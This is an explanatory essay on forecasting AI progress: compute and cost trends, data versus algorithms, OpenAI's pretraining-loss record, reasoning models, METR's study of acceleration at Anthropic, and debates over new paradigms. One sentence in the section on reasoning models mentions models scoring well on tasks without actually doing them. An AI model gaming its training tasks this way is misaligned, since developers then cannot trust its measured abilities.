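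Byrnes accepts the threefold rate but thinks distillation explains most of it. In distillation, developers train a small, cheap model on the output of a large one. As the large models improve, the small ones reach scores that previously required a much bigger model. Unlike an ordinary compute multiplier, this gain depends on somebody having already paid to train the large model. Epoch AI points out that it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't let the same budget reach new ones.

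The 13-fold estimate covers everything that affects the price. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores in mathematics, science and games over time. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold a year for games.

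Prices also fell much faster for newly achieved scores. The price of a given score fell 75× a year at first, but 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins. A reader of their article pointed out that prices can also fall because companies sell at a loss to win customers.

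Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models got bigger and reasoned at greater length. Customers may therefore pay more for the best available performance, even though last year's performance costs far less than before.

### Hardware trends

*Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, tracks several hardware measures. The table also includes two from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

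| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6× | One year, reported in November 2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | The same year |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |

Performance per dollar rose in steps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Someone who fitted a trend only to the flat period would have concluded that hardware progress had almost stopped. Sood and Tellis warn against this mistake in their work on irregular steps.

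The capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew much faster than available arithmetic. Epoch AI measures this capacity with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Agents, like chatbots, generate output token by token, which depends more on memory bandwidth than on peak arithmetic. Counting only arithmetic operations (FLOP) would have missed more than a third of this growth on a logarithmic scale.

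Developers have moved along the existing curve mainly by spending more on training runs, and cheaper computing explains only a small part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs has grown 3.5× a year. If compute grew 5× a year, each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, this improvement accounts for a little over a fifth of the growth in compute, and larger budgets account for the rest.

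Chip supply could slow that movement. Supply grew about 6-fold a year in 2023, more than twice the present rate. If the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year while the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the largest run's share of that capacity would nearly double every year, unless developers trained for longer.

### Amodei's estimate

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites a 2020 paper from Amodei's team, which suggested that algorithmic progress shifted the curve by about 1.68× a year. Amodei thought the rate had probably risen a lot since then, noted that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware, and guessed that the current number was about 4×. The paper is almost certainly *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, equivalent to 1.68×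 a year. It treated hardware as a separate multiplier.

Byrnes finds the fourfold annual rate implausible for algorithms. Over seven years, it would compound to about 16,000×. Even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000× over that period. Byrnes puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than 10×, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Better data and methods for long texts might explain part of the difference. Byrnes suspects that much of the rest is engineering gains that also appear in the growth of compute.

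Byrnes's main example is the company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, until its engineers restore it. Suppose the company doubled its stock from 10,000 chips to 20,000 of the same type:

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineers' work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

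The company can now do twice as much arithmetic as before. It is correct to say either that chips doubled and utilisation did not change, or that the purchase gave a 1.33× gain and the engineers a further 1.5×, which also multiply to 2. It is wrong to multiply the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5×, which gives 3. A forecaster who repeated this error every year for seven years would produce an estimate 17 times too high.

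In the other example, a new chip computes faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. Engineers adapt the training method so that the model loses little accuracy, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The new chip's peak rate per dollar already includes that gain, even though achieving it took engineering work.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay replied that Amodei was giving a rate for 2025, which need not have applied for seven years. Byrnes thinks this reading is too generous. A stronger defence is that Amodei's rate may include hardware gains, since he counts new hardware among the things that shift the curve and gives his examples in dollars. The fourfold rate would then be the yearly fall in the cost of a given result. Dividing it by the 1.49× that Epoch AI measures for chips leaves about 2.7× for better methods, data and engineering, almost the same as the rate in the 2024 study.

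On this reading, a forecaster should multiply Amodei's figure by the growth in spending. In the example, the company spends twice as much on chips and gets twice as much arithmetic, so the cost per operation hasn't changed, the multiplier is 1, and nothing is counted twice. Amodei did not publish the calculation behind the 4×, but if he multiplied the gains that individual teams reported, the engineers' 1.5× would be among them and the defence would fail.

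### How much comes from data

All the training estimates measure compute directly, and forecasters usually call the remainder algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this name is misleading because much of the remainder comes from better training data. Companies act as if data matters. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

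Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with the kind of experiment that Whitfill recommends. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using every combination. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, the public counterpart of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

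At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han's largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over six years, or about 1.51× a year. Better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24× a year. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute gains overlap a good deal. Their product is 44×, while the joint improvement was about 15×, or 1.57× a year. The MIT team found a similar shortfall when it combined several components.

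A rate of 1.57× is well below the 2024 study's 2.8× but well above the 12% left by the full version of Whitfill's correction. Patel and Han give several reasons why their estimate may be too low. Small models cannot show gains that appear only at scale or with long texts, and the experiments left out better tokenizers, synthetic data (text that AI models write) and material from human experts. The choice of test also affects the estimate. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText on these benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

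Data's large share may not hold for frontier models. Large models can learn from a much wider range of text than small ones, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think that compute multipliers understate the value of work on models, which they believe contributed mainly by keeping very large runs stable and affordable.

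Better data can improve efficiency without faster hardware or a new architecture, and it can affect the curve in different ways. The multiplier from filtering may shrink with scale, as it does with 4-bit arithmetic. But the experiments that predicted scaling exponents from the statistics of text suggest that a different kind of data could make the curve steeper. Data can also run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a single archive of web pages, and selecting from the same pages can improve the data only so much.

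Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were becoming more important, including larger changes to architecture at DeepSeek and Google, the spread of the Muon optimizer, and reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also depended partly on data, because it works only if a model sometimes finds the right answer by itself, and pretraining on better text had made models good enough to do so.

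### Looking for a new curve in a trend

If a new paradigm changes the speed of progress, statisticians can look for a bend in the trend. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to their capability scores, using a computer to find where the lines should meet. The break came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

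The break came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so its date does not fit the obvious explanation that reasoning models caused it. The method is also prone to false alarms, and in simulated data with no acceleration it detected one 38% of the time on average. When the simulations did include a doubling of speed, the method usually found it within two or three months. A break in the trend is therefore a good reason to look for a new paradigm, but only weak evidence that one has begun.

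A bend in the trend also doesn't show whether the cause was a new kind of model, a sudden increase in spending or a better dataset. A straight line doesn't rule out a new paradigm either, since the Transformer could take over while the efficiency trend stayed smooth. More measurements of the same kind would not settle the question, because compute, data and methods have all improved together. A record from a single company, such as the one OpenAI published of its models' loss on its own code, at least uses the same test throughout.

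Missing a new curve may cause only a small forecasting error at first. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, and found that it only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But the error grows with time. If the two slopes from the break test each continued for three years, the trend lines would end up about 1.0 apart, nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

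## Company records: a plateau, reasoning models and the acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's models' loss in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, as they stood after pretraining. The test text was a fixed sample of the company's own code, kept out of the training data. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token.

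GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did somewhat better. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped below 0.8 during 2026. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once the company switched to a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%.

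### How fast the loss fell

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these scores, plotted against release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the newest model in the record, which OpenAI has not released.

The slower rate is an average over a period of faster improvement and a plateau. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out at most 15 months apart, and loss fell by 0.08 between them, or at least 0.06 a year. The pace of 2026 is at most about two and a half times as fast as that, so most of the sevenfold difference comes from the plateau.

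Even so, an acceleration is surprising, because a scaling law with fixed constants implies the opposite. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the law gives

yearly fall in loss ≈ α · ln G · (L − E)

As loss L approaches the floor E, the last factor shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute reduces loss by less each year. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln G would have to rise at least 7.1-fold. For example, if effective compute for pretraining had doubled every year during the slow period, it would now have to grow about 137-fold a year. If growth has not sped up that much, α or E must have changed, which would make the new methods candidates for a new curve.

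A company can manage such growth for a short time if it has a backlog of improvements to apply. OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and compute investments and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The LessWrong user gw fills in this account from public information in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run on computing capacity that earlier models had not used. gw considers this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

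The two readings give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five or six months if it kept falling at the recent rate. If OpenAI used up its backlog and loss returned to the earlier slope, it would take about three years.

It is also unclear how much underlying progress the fall in loss represents, because nobody knows the floor for this code. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.76, using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text. The exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different.

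| Assumed floor | Reducible loss for GPT-4o | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.46 + 0.30 = 0.76 | 6× |
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.46 | 19× |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.26 | 114× |

A floor of 0 is impossible, but even the last row does not require a new kind of method. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, two years would supply a factor of 25, and refinements would need to add less than another factor of 5.

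### Doubts about the measurement

Pachocki lists four problems with log-perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, especially in reasoning. Finally, because the floor is unknown, progress will appear to slow as models approach it, even though each small gain may represent a larger improvement in ability.

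The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but accepts that it is possible, partly because the sample of code is small. Every model was tested on the same sample, which limits the effect of an unlucky choice. But because the sample is small and comes from one company, the result depends heavily on what that code contains. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, for example, their loss would have fallen further on this test than on ordinary prose.

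A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. thezvi raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 has a total loss of 91 on a piece of code that its tokenizer splits into 100 tokens, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 95 tokens, an equally good model scores 0.96 per token. A score of 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than it appears, and the plateau would look flatter than it was. This could not account for the steep fall, which came almost two years after the switch.

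Results from other companies give some reason to think the fall is real. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Loss dropped sharply for the November model, which also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index. An artefact of OpenAI's code would not cause a similar drop at Anthropic.

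### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models during the plateau, when someone who followed only log-perplexity would have concluded that the company was making almost no progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with a comparison of loss and AECI scores. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. The table gives figures from IT之家 for OpenAI's models.

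| Model | Type | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Without reasoning training | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Reasoning | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Without reasoning training | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 used more pretraining and gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. Kaplan therefore objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

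To measure the gain from reasoning, Ho and Berg converted it into an equivalent amount of pretraining. Their August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, works in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores and training compute for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the amount of pretraining compute.
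3. Use the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute used to train the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

The result was about 9× for o1 and GPT-4o on the GPQA Diamond science test. The central estimate across three benchmarks and several pairs of models was around 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. The extra training probably increased the compute used to train each model by less than 20%.

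Ho and Berg divided the gain by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose long reasoning customers can switch on or off. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean factors of roughly 3× each in the 10× total. Even with long reasoning off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, and switching it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. A compute multiplier for training leaves out the cost of these extra tokens, which customers pay on every query.

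Ho and Berg consider their estimate highly uncertain. Companies rarely disclose which ordinary model lies behind a reasoning model, so some of their pairings of the two are guesses. Improvements in pretraining over the same period also affect the fitted curve and could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain also varies by task. For Claude 3.7 with the longest thinking time, it was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement.

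### Tests for an acceleration

A single multiplier cannot show whether reasoning models also improve faster from one generation to the next. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this with four measures: its capability index, a combined mathematics index, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The researchers fitted eight curves to early data on each measure, and these ranged from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

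For three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line began with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the tests support an acceleration more firmly than a clean split between reasoning models and the rest.

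WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and companies have not specially trained their models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break harder to detect. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

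The size of the acceleration varies between measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 40% for the time horizon, starting in October 2024, while Ho and colleagues found a near doubling for the capability index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that the two measures may share an artefact, since people design benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. In that case, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

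### Are reasoning models a new curve?

By the earlier yardstick, the best argument for a new curve is that reasoning models respond to new inputs. Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on thinking time raises their scores, while the loss from pretraining stays the same. Developers also have new problems to solve, such as writing large numbers of tasks with checkable answers and stopping a model from scoring well without doing the task. Dosi would count such problems as a sign of a new paradigm. Pretraining may also be unable to deliver the same results in practice. Ho and Berg note that a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's would need more text than exists.

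Reasoning models can also be seen as a refinement. They are still Transformers, they run on the same chips, and they start from the same pretraining. Pachocki describes the later stages of training as drawing out abilities that a model already has. He writes that GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this led OpenAI to train for it. A 10-fold gain is also limited, and about 13 ordinary improvements of 1.2× each would match it.

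Epoch AI measured progress against time, but the yardstick for a steeper curve is progress against compute, so the faster trend does not show whether the curve has become steeper. Developers started with little compute for reinforcement learning and could multiply it very quickly, so scores could rise faster even if each tenfold increase in compute raised them by no more than before.

This rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute must also end. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold while raising its total by only about half. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as the rest of training, it can grow only as fast as the total. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, this catch-up could plausibly explain the recent acceleration. If the catch-up ended soon, it would leave progress less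 than a year ahead of the older trend.

On balance, reasoning models qualify as a new curve because they gave developers new inputs that raise performance. The evidence does not show that this curve is steeper than the old one for a given increase in compute, or how high it goes. The new curve depends on the old one, since reinforcement learning needs a good base model.

### METR's study of Anthropic

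METR studied the recent acceleration inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and about 15 interviews with staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

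METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The answers took little effort, and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

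METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline here, may have been unusually slow, and that AECI emphasises tasks with checkable answers. Either could exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates still seemed to be rising, and METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

The shape of the rise is also debatable. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Part of the 1.9× would then come from a single step up in model size, and a forecaster who extended the 1.9× trend would count that step again every year.

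### How much comes from algorithms

Kaplan said in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which agrees with METR's position on compute. His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a supporting figure. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports him as saying that training took less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

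This figure is low for the trend. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024. Fivefold growth each year would bring that to almost 10²⁷ by 2026, about ten times the ceiling that McCandlish gave. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out higher figures for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, which are the ones of most interest to forecasters.

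"Algorithmic progress" is also a broad category that can include better data, reinforcement learning and hundreds of small changes to the training recipe. METR's finding about AI assistance has the same limitation, because the capability index might rise equally quickly whether AI helped researchers find ordinary refinements twice as fast or helped them find one method with a better exponent.

METR saw much of the information that could help distinguish between these possibilities. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency, the strength of its models in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and improvements in utilisation and the use of data. These correspond closely to the factors in the accounting identity for effective compute. But Anthropic had the right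 to remove confidential material, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the cuts limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended the cuts, saying that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster.

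To tell whether progress came from many refinements or a new method, outsiders would need the loss and training compute of models of several sizes, trained with both the old and new recipes. OpenAI has published loss without compute. Anthropic has published a loss curve and an upper limit on compute that covers most of its 2026 models.

The missing exponent could matter a great deal. Suppose two companies have reached the same loss and face the same floor, but one used refinements that left its exponent at 0.093 and the other used a method that raised it to 0.12. Their records look identical today. If the second company then uses 100 times its current compute, the first will need about 380 times its own to reach the same loss.

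## How forecasters use the distinction

Outsiders cannot tell from the companies' published figures whether recent progress comes from a method with a better exponent, so forecasters argue about paradigms in more general terms. Some researchers hold that language models will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, however much they are refined. Many people conclude from this that AGI is far away, which also assumes that a successor to language models will take a long time to arrive.

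### The case that language models will fall short

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded the company AMI Labs, thinks language models lack a way to predict what their actions will do. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of the missing part, a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. A system with a good world model could plan by testing actions in the model before taking them.

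LeCun considers language unusually easy to model because text consists of a limited set of symbols, so a model can assign a probability to each one that might come next. The possible next states of the physical world can't be listed in this way. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese news report, gives the example of pushing an open bottle of water. A person knows that it may fall over but cannot say in which direction, let alone predict every pixel of the scene. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next state and ignores details such as texture and lighting. LeWorldModel, a JEPA model with only 15 million parameters, succeeded 96% of the time on simple control tasks and planned up to nearly 50 times as fast as existing methods. This shows that the approach can work at a small scale, but not how much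 it would improve with more compute.

LeCun would still use language models. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he considers them excellent at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, and in his design they would handle language while a world model handled planning. But he rejects forecasts that rest on language models alone. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he opposes Amodei's call to slow frontier AI partly because he thinks language models are too limited to pose the danger Amodei describes.

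LeCun has given dates, which is unusual in this debate. 鉅亨網 quotes him as expecting everyone to see the need for a paradigm shift by early 2027, although nobody may have a solution by then. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. In late November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki still expected further falls in pretraining loss to bring transformative capabilities.

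The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes a different remedy, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that such hybrids are the most promising route to systems that recognise patterns and reason reliably. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises people who extrapolate METR's time horizon. He compares this to assuming that a baby who doubles its weight in four months will keep doubling it until college. He also objects that the measure uses a 50% success rate, which reveals little about reliability. Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, rather than larger models.

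Marcus makes a similar point in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), about the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He calls the result amazing but notes that the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's model for months. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. This fits Epoch AI's tests, in which progress accelerated on tasks with easily checked answers.

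Marcus's diagnosis does not imply a long delay, however. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises a 2026 interview in which Marcus said the major AI companies had quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods. If so, they started on the hybrid approach while progress was speeding up. A forecaster who agreed with Marcus about the method and expected a slowdown until the companies changed course would have been wrong about the timing.

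### Alexander's Lindy calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one would take. That depends on how much has to change. Alexander thinks LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but not language models. That change would be about as large as the arrival of the Transformer in 2017. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. That might be as large a change as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

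Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule assumes that forecasters know nothing else about the process and have come upon it at a random moment. On Astral Codex Ten, he uses the example of a geyser. A visitor would need extraordinary luck to arrive within an hour of the next eruption if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but if it was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

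Suppose a paradigm is t years old and the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It survives another x years only if that share is now below t/(t + x), so

probability of no successor within x years = t / (t + x)

With t = 9, the probability is 9/12, or 75%, after three years and 50% after nine. A successor therefore has a 25% chance of arriving within three years.

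| Chance that a successor has arrived | Change as large as the Transformer (9 years ago) | Change as large as deep learning (16 years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

Alexander uses the top two rows to argue that AGI shouldn't be dismissed as remote just because it would require a new paradigm. That conclusion is fair, but the bottom row follows from the same formula, so anyone who accepts a one-in-four chance of a successor by 2029 should accept an equal chance that none arrives until after 2053.

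*New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers two objections. The first is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next paradigm should take longer. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as ideas get harder to find, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon have AIs doing research too. The second objection is that a new idea takes years to produce results. For example, five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and that companies could now give a promising method enormous amounts of compute almost at once. Alexander therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

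The choice of starting date is a more serious problem. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a new paradigm, the median wait for the next one is only two years. The dates also depend on hindsight. Few people in 2018 knew how much the Transformer would matter, and its successor may already have been published without anyone recognising it.

The assumption of ignorance affects short-term forecasts less than long-term ones. If new paradigms arrived at random but at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the age of the current one would be irrelevant. The chance of a successor within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. But the chance would reach 75% after about 12 years instead of 27.

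Finally, the next large advance might not be the one that LeCun or Marcus thinks AGI needs. If only half of such advances supplied the missing ability, the chance of getting that ability within three years would be roughly 13%. The chance of getting everything AGI needs would be lower still if it required several separate breakthroughs.

### Whether a successor would resume the trend

Alexander also thinks a new paradigm might make little difference to the rate of progress. Leading companies have little reason to risk money on new approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If those improvements stopped, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume at about the same rate. A forecast that extended today's trend would then be roughly right, even if language models fell short.

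This resembles Kurzweil's argument about nested S-curves and has the same weak point. The airspeed record, which Alexander cites, stalled because nobody wanted to pay for the next technology. Money is less likely to be the obstacle in AI, since Brown University reports that AMI Labs alone has raised more than $1 billion for world models. It is much less certain that any available proposal would work at scale, and Alexander offers no evidence for a delay of only a few months.

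Alexander has better evidence that people tend to announce the end of a trend too early. Astral Codex Ten describes forecasts of solar power that predicted a levelling-off year after year while deployment kept growing. In early 2026, a team from Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would slow, but the next model released was far above their curve. Both are selected examples of failed forecasts, so they cannot show how often predictions of a slowdown come true. Many people date the start of the scaling era to 2019, and after seven years the Lindy formula gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend will end within two years.

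### Sudden or smooth change

Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm but thinks it would arrive abruptly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought about what happens when people start doing something new in machine learning. One, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that they soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that there are a huge number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

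Byrnes belongs to the first school. If a new paradigm can reach AGI and developers get close to its efficiency ceiling within months, society would have little time between the first working version and a very powerful one. Byrnes also expects this paradigm to need very little compute and no large collection of training data, so developers could test ideas much faster than they can with language models. Byrnes sees the history of language models as modest evidence that developers approach such ceilings quickly, because most improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer seem to have been small.

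The NanoGPT speedrun supports both schools in part. Contestants quickly gained a lot from published techniques, as the first school would expect, but they were still finding small improvements two years later.

Forecasters who expect smooth progress distinguish between a technology's design and its performance. The car was a new design, but the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses at getting people around. Early refrigerators were poor too, and some contaminated their ice with ammonia. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one, and people switch when it becomes slightly better, so the best available performance changes gradually even though the design changes abruptly.

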